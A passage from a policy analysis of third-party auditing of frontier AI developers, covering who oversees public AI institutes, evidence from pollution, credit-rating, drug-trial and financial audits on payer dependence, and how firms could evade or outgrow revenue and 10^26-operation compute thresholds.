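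They then ranked the industries by "criticality", which combines how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risks are, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information is. They used rough stand-ins for these, such as the government's secrecy classification for sensitivity. Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market.

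In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. In cybersecurity for nuclear power plants, officials and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, but only officials judge it. For telecommunications devices that use radio frequencies, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government checks only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues would divide the work on AI similarly. Public bodies would take a direct part in the most important safety tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision would audit governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary access to the model. The public bodies might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU.

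This division makes practical sense because a government can give its staff security clearances and a legal right to enter a developer's offices. The developer then couldn't cut off their access after an embarrassing report.

The study is weaker evidence that public auditors are independent. It doesn't measure whether the nine regimes work, or show that high criticality causes governments to step in. Stein and colleagues define independence mainly as freedom from conflicts of interest involving the audited company, such as the company choosing or paying the auditor. They count public bodies among the most independent auditors, but caution that their ratings describe an ideal. They consider only civilian audits. So the study doesn't cover the situation in the Anthropic dispute, where the government was a military customer with its own reasons to want fewer restrictions.

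According to the California court's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies also evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for use. Any careful buyer would do this, but a buyer's tests can't replace independent oversight, because the buyer may want a capability that an overseer ought to question.

### Who can redirect the public institutes?

The United States and Britain both have public institutes that test advanced models. To assess their independence, it is more useful to ask who sets their budget, who appoints their leaders and who can change their task than to calculate the government's share of their funding, since the state is supposed to pay for its own agencies.

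The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, without needing a new law, renamed it and told it to enhance American innovation as well as evaluate models for security risks.

The June 2026 House draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute but little protection. The commerce secretary would appoint the director and the staff, and the section that creates the director's post sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal. The draft authorises $100m a year for 2027 to 2029, and CAISI could also collect fees from IVOs and large developers. The section would expire after three years, so the center would have to start seeking renewal from Congress almost as soon as it opened.

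The same office would speed up the adoption of AI, test models, and license and discipline the IVOs. An official who revoked an IVO's licence for being too lenient might therefore slow the adoption that the office was supposed to encourage. The office would also have to consult the defense secretary and the intelligence agencies on how it tests models. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave the rules for IVOs to an under secretary, also in the Commerce Department.

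Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar weakness. The government created it in 2023, without a statute, inside the department for science and technology, which pays for it and also promotes AI use in the British economy. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same day, the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore using AI in public services.

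Ministers in both countries could change what their institute looked for by making an announcement, and outsiders would struggle to notice a danger that the institute had stopped testing for. Neither episode involved a minister changing a test result, and concentrating on security may have been a sensible use of scarce experts.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that decides who qualifies as an IVO need not belong to the government, which would limit the government's power over it. They add that it may be wise to protect the body from political shifts, funding restrictions and the salary caps that apply to public agencies. Their model is ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees using expert reviewers, published criteria and a formal appeals process. Higher salaries would help, since developers can outbid any ministry for technical staff.

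A private body would still need the state. ABET can do its work without compelling anyone to reveal secrets, but an AI overseer may need legal power to obtain confidential evidence. Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund would also need a law to make companies pay, and a publicly accountable body would approve its fees. Politicians would keep some influence over such an organisation, but they would need to change a law to redirect it, which is slower and more visible than making an announcement.

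Security agencies could also gain too much influence. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every leading model would soon make discoveries of military value and could become an arm of the intelligence services. They would let a small group with security clearances use threat intelligence to improve the tests, but would not let the government write the tests. They would also decide from the start which results the body may publish, because officials tend to classify more over time when there are no set limits.

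The United States has separated promotion from oversight before. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the nuclear weapons programme, promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress split it up in 1974. Congress gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members serve fixed five-year terms. Fixed terms also offer limited protection. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

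AI oversight could require a similar separation once a government's purchases from one developer exceed, say, $50m a year. The developer's overseer would then have to be an agency that neither buys AI from it nor has a duty to promote the industry. Anthropic's agreement could have exceeded that threshold, although it was a small part of the company's revenue. Private evaluators need a different rule. An evaluator that gets more than half its income from one national government could still test developers' models, but it would have to disclose the share in its reports and leave assessments of that government's own use of AI to others.

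## Does dependence on one payer change what auditors report?

Limits on an auditor's income from one client, donor or government are based on the assumption that auditors report differently when they depend on one payer. Research on factory pollution, credit ratings and drug trials supports that assumption, while research on company accounts mostly does not. None of this research supports a particular percentage for the limit.

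### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence is a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant picks and pays its own auditor, who visits three times to measure pollutants in its air and wastewater. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

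The researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

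The reformed system differed in four ways. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers re-checked a fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

Together these changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some cheating continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'. The plants also polluted less, and the largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had faced the harshest penalties. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one. So the reform changed how firms behaved and did not just attract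 more honest firms.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, and they argue the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, paying from a central pool wouldn't stop them looking for lenient ones. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests the bonuses had their own effect, but that comparison was not randomised. A government that copied only the central pool might get much less than an 80% reduction.

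The old system also shows that an auditor can have many clients and still mislead the public. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year. If every plant paid the same fee, a team at that limit would earn less than 7% of its audit income from each one, which is within a 10% cap. A firm also had to leave a plant after three years, the kind of rotation that some people recommend for AI. Neither rule helped much, probably because an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect work from other plants too.

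### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies seem to treat large clients better. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, studied securities backed by mortgages and other loans that Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated between 1999 and 2011. For each deal, they added up the value of the issuer's securities that the agency had rated in the surrounding 12 months. They compared the ratings that the same issuer received from agencies to which it gave different amounts of business, controlling for each deal's risk, including how many borrowers had fallen behind on payments.

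Across 1,404 deal-agency pairs, issuers that gave an agency more business tended to get better ratings from it. Efing and Hau converted the ratings into the extra interest that investors would normally demand for securities of that grade. When an issuer gave an agency roughly four times as much business, this extra interest was about a third lower according to their equation, or 41% lower by an approximation. The difference was only about 0.04 percentage points on an average deal, but it applied to a market worth trillions of dollars.

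The study is observational, and issuers may have sent more work to agencies that already rated them generously. That would also be a failure of independence, but the leniency would have come before the fees. Other research is consistent with the study's finding. Efing and Hau cite work by He, Qian and Strahan from 2011 and 2012, which found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from issuers with a large market share, as they would if they suspected that the agencies had favoured those issuers.

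The favours were larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006. Both results are worrying for AI auditing. Outsiders struggle to spot a generous rating of a complicated security, and a generous assessment of an unreleased model would probably be at least as hard to spot.

These agencies would mostly have passed a percentage cap on income from one client. Banco Santander gave S&P $314bn of securities to rate over the period, more than any other issuer gave any of the three agencies. That was about 4.5% of the $7tn of securities in Efing and Hau's full sample. Santander's share of S&P's income may have been different, but it was probably well below 10%.

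Changing who pays changes the bias and may not remove it. Efing and Hau cite a comparison in which an agency paid by its subscribers produced more accurate and timelier ratings than Moody's, which was paid by issuers. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that agencies paid by investors may lean towards what those investors want, although scrutiny from the rated company's own investors can counteract this. An AI auditor paid by insurers or by a developer's business customers could have a similar problem.

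### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products, so researchers can compare company-funded trials with trials that had other funders. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that made these comparisons. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

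Industry-sponsored trials were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

The sponsored trials did about as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and they reported better blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A reviewer who inspected only the methods would have missed the problem. AI auditors could likewise follow a good written procedure and still reach slanted conclusions.

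Part of the difference might arise because companies test better drugs or compare them with weaker ones. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that companies do both. To remove these effects, Oostrom compared antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. The initial sample was 509 published trials, according to ScienceBlog. The antidepressant Effexor, for example, beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three with other funding.

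On average, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this effect arose because companies' trials were more likely to be published when their own drug did well. The gap shrank once Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. So a sponsor with some control over which results are published can bias the public record without anyone falsifying a result.

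A little evidence exists on whether sharing the cost helps. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. The rate was still very high with mixed funding, and the gap could have other causes because the two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment.

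### Why company auditors look different

Studies of financial auditors often examine going-concern opinions, which are formal warnings that a company may not survive the coming year. These warnings can frighten lenders and investors, so an auditor who wanted to please a client would be reluctant to issue one.

Auditors issue a going-concern warning when they have substantial doubt that a client can stay in business. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between these warnings and the fees auditors earned from the same client, whether for audits, for other services such as consulting, or in total. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* also found no significant link with fees among 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, all of which arguably deserved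 a warning.

Later work on client importance comes closer to measuring what a cap on funding share would limit. Li found that auditors' dependence on a client's fees made no significant difference to their warnings in 2001. In 2003, shortly after the Enron scandal, auditors were more likely to warn about the clients they depended on most, the opposite of what regulators fear. Kao, Li and Zhang extended the data to 2011 in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity* and found little relation after 2003. They concluded that the extra caution had probably been a temporary reaction to public scrutiny.

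But Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors issued fewer warnings to distressed clients that paid them more for services other than auditing. The auditors may have been lenient, or the extra work may have taught them which clients would recover.

The usual explanation for the weak results is reputation. An auditor that hides a large client's problems may keep the fee, but if the client then collapses, the auditor could face lawsuits and lose its other clients. A simple calculation shows when this threat is strong enough. Suppose a client supplies a share *s* of the auditor's income and will leave if it gets a bad report. If the auditor covers up the problem, there is a probability *p* that someone finds out, and the auditor then loses a fraction *d* of its other income. Counting only money, a cover-up pays when

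*s* > *p* × *d* × (1 − *s*), or equivalently *s* > *pd* / (1 + *pd*)

If the chance of discovery is 20% and discovery would cost the auditor half its other income, covering up for a client is profitable when that client provides more than about 9% of the auditor's income. This threshold rises to about 17% if the chance of discovery is 40%, and falls to 2.4% if the chance is 5%.

Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52m in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. The scandal destroyed Andersen, a far greater loss than the fee, but the risk of such a loss hadn't deterred misconduct by its auditors. The Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron much more than the firm did.

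Reputation would probably protect AI audits less well than financial audits. When a listed company fails, investors lose money and have lawyers who can find out why. A weakness that an AI auditor missed might never cause a visible accident. And because the auditor's other clients would also be developers, a reputation for leniency might bring in business, as it probably did in Gujarat.

The weak results may also reflect poor measurement. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raises the possibility that going-concern opinions and similar measures are too crude to detect a loss of independence. An auditor might give way on many small judgements and still issue a going-concern warning because everybody would notice if it were missing.

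### Is there a jump at 10%, 15% or 30%?

A cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one payer would be easiest to defend if auditors reported honestly below some share and dishonestly above it. The studies above weren't designed to find such a threshold.

| Evidence | How it measures dependence | Why it can't locate a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Old system or reformed system | Compares only two arrangements |
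| Efing and Hau | Value of the business an issuer gives an agency | Main equation assumes a smooth relation |
| Cochrane | Industry sponsor or another funder | Doesn't grade sponsors by share |
| *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* | Industry funding alone or mixed | Mixed funding could mean 5% or 95% |
| Kao and colleagues | Dependence on a client's fees | Finds little relation after 2003 |

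Efing and Hau come closest to showing a gradual relation, but their equation would have smoothed over any jump. A proper test would need many auditors who get more than 15% of their income from one client, many who get less, and an independent check on what they should have reported. It would also have to be done in a field without a 15% rule, because where the rule exists, auditors above the line face an outside review and may behave differently for that reason.

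The reputation calculation suggests that auditors' reporting is unlikely to change sharply at one shared level of dependence. Each auditor may have its own tipping point, which depends on how likely discovery is and how much it would harm the auditor. These points would vary across the market, so the average relation between dependence and reporting would look gradual.

Drafters therefore can't derive the threshold from research on bias, but if bias rises gradually with dependence, graduated consequences would make more sense than a single cut-off. The calculation also suggests that a regulator can let auditors earn a higher share of their income from one payer if it re-checks more audits, because re-checks make misreporting more likely to be discovered.

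A hard cap is better based on whether the auditor could survive losing the client. Suppose an evaluator spends what it earns each year and holds three months' spending in reserve. If it loses a client worth 15% of its income and cuts nothing, the reserve lasts 20 months. At 30% it lasts 10 months, and at 50% only six. If finding a replacement takes about a year, the highest safe share is 25%. An evaluator with six months in reserve could accept 50% by this measure, but it would still have a strong motive to keep the client happy. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit, and concern about bias is a reason to set the cap lower.

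### Access as a form of dependence

The terms AI evaluators work under are better documented than any effect of the payer on their findings. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. An AI developer can have control over publication without paying the evaluator, and in drug research such control accounted for most of the sponsorship effect that Oostrom measured.

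A direct test would give the same unreleased model to several evaluators, some paid by the developer and some by others, and compare their reports. This would be hard to run because there are few evaluators, and they specialise in different risks and use different methods, so two honest teams could easily disagree. Having a second team repeat a sample of the first team's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would be more practical, but that team would also need access to the model.

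Losing access may be a bigger threat to an evaluator than losing fees, because a foundation or government can replace a developer's money but only the developer can provide its unreleased model. An evaluator that works only with public products will find out about a danger after release, and its staff may leave for organisations with more access.

A developer can also show displeasure in milder ways, such as giving the evaluator five days with the next model instead of three weeks, or withholding the version without safeguards. Each choice could have an innocent explanation, such as a tight release schedule, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether displeasure was the reason. An evaluator that knows this may soften its report without being asked.

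A company's control of data can also prevent outsiders from checking for bias. In medicine, for example, one manufacturer sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials of a vacuum treatment for wounds. *Negative pressure wound therapy* concludes that the available data were not enough to judge how industry sponsorship had affected the field.

Developers have reasons not to abuse this power. They want outside evaluations that customers and governments will believe, and cutting off a respected evaluator after a critical report would look bad. These reasons are weakest when the finding is most damaging, because the developer then has the most to gain from delay.

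A developer's funding share can leave out most of this dependence. For example, an evaluator with an income of $10m might earn $500,000 in fees from one developer and receive $4m in grants to test that developer's unreleased models. The developer's funding share is 5%, which is within every cap discussed so far. If the developer withdrew access, the evaluator could no longer do the work that brings in $4.5m, or 45%, of its income. It would lose at most that much, since donors might let it spend the grants on something else.

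## How can thresholds be evaded or become outdated?

A funding share can understate an evaluator's dependence even when everyone reports honestly, and it can be much more misleading when a developer or evaluator has a reason to stay under a limit. Limits can also become outdated as technology and prices change, even if nobody tries to avoid them.

### Clustering just below the line

When audits are compulsory above a fixed size, some organisations stay just below that size. St.Clair (2016), in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Regulatory Thresholds*, measured this in New York. Until 2014, New York charities that asked the public for money needed an accountant's review of their accounts if their yearly revenue was above $100,000, and a full audit if it was above $250,000.

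St.Clair sorted 30,841 New York charities by revenue and compared the number at each level with a smooth curve that estimated how many there would have been without the thresholds. Charities in other states provided a second comparison. More New York charities than expected were just below each threshold. Those near the lower threshold reported about $1,300 less revenue than the curve predicted, and those near the higher one about $1,400 less. These small differences suggest that a threshold mostly affects organisations already close to it.

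After Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to pay an auditor to check the internal controls behind their accounts, but regulators postponed the requirement for companies with less than $75m of shares held by outsiders. In *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found that some small companies stayed under the threshold by investing less than comparable companies, paying out more cash and reducing the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to hold down a share price.

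*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of the $75m threshold. Here too, some companies seemed to be managing their size to avoid the rule, so Iliev grouped them by their size in 2002, before they had a reason to manage it. Complying raised audit fees and made reported earnings more cautious, but on balance it lowered the market value of small companies, which gave them an incentive to avoid the rule.

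In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found far more companies with 49 employees than with 50, and estimated that the laws cost companies the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

A cluster below a line doesn't show whether organisations stayed small or only said they had. St.Clair's method can't separate a charity that turned down a donation from one that left it out of its accounts. Gao and colleagues found real changes, such as lower investment, alongside changes in what companies reported. In France, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues later found that the cluster at 49 employees was much weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts on companies' tax returns, so many companies had probably under-reported their staff. Homonoff, Spreen and St.Clair found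 a similar effect at a threshold that isn't set by law. Donors treat negative net assets as a sign that a charity is in trouble, and some charities inflate their reported assets to stay above zero.

A developer that avoids an audit by training a smaller model may end up with a slightly less capable system, but understating the training compute doesn't make anything safer.

AI developers would find some thresholds much easier to avoid than others. A company heading for $510m in revenue would have to turn away $10m in sales to stay under Illinois's $500m threshold, and if it was growing fast, it would have to turn away far more the next year. Few would do that to avoid an audit costing a few million dollars. But cutting a planned training run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 0.99 × 10^26 would save money and barely change the model. If developers cluster below any threshold, it will probably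 be the compute threshold.

### Splitting, delaying and renaming

The simplest way for a company to stay below a size threshold is to split in two. St.Clair cites research by Onji on Japanese businesses that separately incorporated parts of their operations to stay below the threshold for value-added tax. The AI laws guard against this by adding up affiliates' figures, but a cloud provider that owned 30% of a laboratory and bought most of its output might not control the laboratory. The two would then not be affiliates, and the provider's revenue would not be added to the laboratory's.

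Companies can also split a model's training between them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that modifies an existing model must count the original training as well as its own. Suppose a company with high revenue trains a model using 0.8 × 10^26 operations, and an unrelated startup finishes it with another 0.3 × 10^26. The startup has trained a model above the compute threshold but is too small to need an audit. The large company could license the finished model back and argue that it never crossed the threshold itself. A regulator might answer that the large company had "initiated the training" of a model that did, which also counts under the bill.

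An auditor can also split its income between businesses. Suppose an audit firm gets $1m of its $10m income from developer A, and the firm's owners also run a consultancy that gets $4m of its $10m income from A. The audit firm gets 10% of its income from A, which is under a 15% cap, but the two businesses together get 25%. A rule that counts the payer's affiliates but not the auditor's would miss this.

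Companies can evade tests based on one year or several consecutive years by moving income between years. If a bank supplies 20% of an auditor's fees for two years and 14% in the third, and then repeats the pattern, its average share is 18%, but the EU's rule for auditors never applies because the share never exceeds 15% for three consecutive years. A developer can do the same in Illinois, where the test is revenue in the preceding calendar year. A developer on course for $505m in 2028 could postpone a $10m contract from December to January and delay its audit duty by a year. Sending the invoice late wouldn't be enough, because companies generally have to record revenue when they provide the service. Under the FRONTIER Act, which adds up 36 months and repeats the test every month, postponing the contract would gain the developer about a month.

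A donor can easily avoid a cap on its share of an evaluator's income by giving through an intermediary. If a foundation gives $8m to an evaluator with $20m in income, its share is 40%. If it sends $3m of that through another charity, its direct share falls to 25%, which is under a 30% cap. With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives money to a charity that manages the account, then recommends who should receive it, and the grant arrives in the charity's name. Under the American public support test, this could even make the evaluator look more broadly supported, because grants from publicly supported charities usually count in full as public support.

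Some intermediaries do reduce dependence. If the second charity chooses its own recipients and the foundation can't overrule it, the evaluator has one more funder to fall back on. An inspector would have to find out who really chose the evaluator, which the accounts won't show.

If a rule covers only some kinds of income, payers can evade it by renaming a payment. A government can get around the EU's funding test by calling a grant a contract. Similarly, a developer facing a cap on audit fees could pay part of the fee as a research grant.

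Developers can also relabel spending. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds cover AI development but not the cost of serving customers, and a developer may use the same computers for both. For example, a company might train its next model on customers' conversations, then argue that the computing used to produce those conversations was not a development cost.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a closely related problem, which is how to limit the computing that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. The most robust definition they consider counts everything an AI company does, but they reject it partly because it would discourage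 safety research. That objection is weaker for an audit threshold, since counting safety spending would only bring a developer's audit forward.

### Payments without money and auditors in name only

A cap that counts only cash leaves out free computing. Suppose developer B's fees make up $2m of the evaluator's $20m income, or 10%, and B also gives the evaluator computing credits with a list price of $1.5m. Counting the credits at that price raises B's share to about 16%, above a 15% cap. But if the credits cost B only $300,000 to provide, B could argue for using that figure, which gives a share of about 11%.

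If every kind of access counted as payment, an auditor would get closer to the cap with every test, and testing a model properly takes thousands of runs. A drafter could reasonably exclude access used for the required assessment but count credits that the auditor may spend on its own research, valued at the price the auditor would otherwise have paid.

A developer could also hire a lead auditor in name only, using the subcontracting that Brundage and colleagues favour to get around a cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. For example, a large accounting firm could sign a $1.5m audit, keep $200,000 and pass the rest to a five-person laboratory that does all the testing. The developer would provide only a tiny fraction of the accounting firm's income. Although the laboratory would depend on the audit for almost all of its income, its client on paper would be the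 accounting firm.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this for IVOs by extending its conflict-of-interest rules to subcontractors. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, licence applicants must also name the subcontractors they plan to use, and the IVO stays responsible for the whole assessment. The bill's section on annual compliance audits has no similar provision, and its ban on financial interests covers only the developer and the third party the developer retains. An employee of the laboratory might disclose in the audit report that nearly all their employer's income came from the developer, but nothing in the section would clearly stop the laboratory from doing the work.

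Most of these arrangements involve no false statements, so an inspector who checked only the evaluator's income statement would find every figure correct. This weakens one of the main arguments for using a numerical threshold.

### Dilution: when a merger lowers the share

An evaluator can also reduce a payer's share of its funding by adding unrelated income. Suppose the $20m evaluator merges with a consulting business that earns $30m a year. The evaluator's existing payers still pay the same amounts, but each now provides a smaller share of the total.

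| Payer | Payment | Share before merger | Share after merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, fees | $5m | 25% | 10% |
| Developer B, fees | $2m | 10% | 4% |
| One foundation, grant | $8m | 40% | 16% |
| Government contract | $4m | 20% | 8% |

Before the merger, developer A breached a 15% client cap and the foundation breached a 30% funder cap. Afterwards the organisation passes both.

Whether this is evasion depends on what would happen if A left. The evaluation team would be $5m short, and only the consultancy's profit could help fill the gap, because most of its revenue pays the consultants. If the consultancy makes a 10% profit, it can contribute $3m, leaving a gap of $2m, or 10% of the evaluator's old budget, so the new funding share of 10% fairly describes the evaluator's dependence on A. With a 5% profit, the gap is $3.5m, or 17.5% of the old budget, which would be over the cap.

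Both figures assume that the owners would spend the whole profit on rescuing the evaluators. The owners might instead close the evaluation team and keep the consultancy. The evaluators would know this, so they might be as anxious to keep A as before.

The merger could also give the group a new reason to please A. The cap would count consulting that A already buys, so if A were paying $3m of the consultancy's $30m, A's share of the group's revenue would be 16% and the group would fail the test. But the cap doesn't count consulting that the group hopes to sell to A next year, and Arthur Andersen's work for Enron shows why that hope is a concern.

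The merger really diversifies the evaluator's income if the consultancy has few clients in the AI industry and has committed its profits to the evaluation team for several years. If the two businesses share little more than a name and a set of accounts, the evaluator is as dependent as before. These arrangements matter more than the managers' motives, because even a merger made only to meet the cap could leave the evaluators more secure.

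### The ageing of the 10^26 line

A threshold can also fail without anyone trying to avoid it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they were released. Kaplan attributed most of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, although computing power remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

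According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes the later stages of training. This matters because the FRONTIER Act also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Counting those stages helps the threshold cover models that get much of their training after the first stage, but most of the 2026 Claude models still fall below it.

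The laws may still cover Anthropic despite the disclosure, because a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above 10^26. Anthropic said only that "most" of its models fall below that level, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that its largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it.

The compute threshold matters more for individual models. Suppose a large developer has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and nine with 0.8 × 10^26 each. The House bill would require it to hire a compliance auditor every year. But its safety framework would have to cover only the model above the threshold, and it would have to publish a report only when it releases or substantially changes that model. The bill's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident also refer only to models above the threshold. The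 auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, and could find it compliant without examining the nine smaller models.

This gap may already have had consequences. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because of the compute threshold.

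A developer could widen the gap on purpose by training a very large model for internal use and then using its answers to train a smaller model for sale. The House bill counts the computing used for the smaller model's training run and later changes, but it doesn't mention the computing that produced the training data. The developer would still need an audit because it had trained the large model, but the model it sold to millions of people could be below the threshold.

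The problem is likely to get worse. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer may in future be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26. Such a company would never count as a frontier developer under these laws, however high its revenue.

A compute threshold can quickly become outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms divide the computing needed for a given capability by *g* each year, and training a model takes *C* operations today, training an equally capable model will take *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. Nesov guesses that techniques new in 2026 gave roughly a threefold gain. If *g* stayed at 3, a model that took 9 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched with 10^26 in 2028. To keep covering the same capabilities, legislators would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 in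 about two years.

Thresholds in other fields usually become outdated in the opposite way, because inflation makes them too low, as it did with the FDIC's thresholds for banks. New York doubled its audit threshold for charities to $500,000 in 2014 and has since raised it to $1m, the figure Lawyers Alliance (2022) discusses. At 3% inflation, a fixed $500m revenue threshold would be worth about $370m in today's money after ten years.

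This may be why the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. Every two years, the Under Secretary of Commerce would have to consider whether to raise them, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a compute threshold, because more ordinary companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. But as algorithms improve, a smaller run can produce a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

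### Would a lower line be better?

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. To be covered, a developer would also need either more than $500m in yearly revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, or more than $1bn in yearly spending on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make more sense, because the compute needed to train dangerous models could fall.

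McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although Anthropic could also afford compliance better than most.

In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill that would use a threshold of 10^25 operations and that he said Anthropic had written. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that at the end of November he repeated the argument that fixed compliance costs favour rich laboratories over small ones. It puts the leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred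 times the proposed threshold.

Kaplan's disclosure, four days later, suggests that the gap is much smaller, at least for Anthropic. The worry about small companies is reasonable if compute is the only test. But under Anthropic's June proposal, a startup with $50m in revenue and $200m in AI spending would be exempt even if it had used 10^26 operations to train a model. If the draft bill keeps those financial tests, it won't cover most of Silicon Valley, but it will also miss a small company with a dangerous model.

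Switching to a different technical measure wouldn't remove the problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Nobody has proposed using it to trigger audits, but it is attractive because a better algorithm lowers the loss even when the amount of computing stays the same.

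Kaplan objects that loss misses everything a model learns later from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives an example from OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also scored lower on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (137 against 149), so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, the first stage of training, to make the loss look worse without harming the product customers buy. Making a model look worse on broad capability tests is harder, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie by repeating the tests.

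### When a line catches the wrong organisations

A threshold can also be too strict. St.Clair cites Neely's finding that compulsory audits under California's Nonprofit Integrity Act did little to improve charities' financial reports and mainly increased their accounting fees. Auditing an AI developer whose models pose little danger could be similarly wasteful, and would also take up the time of scarce evaluators.

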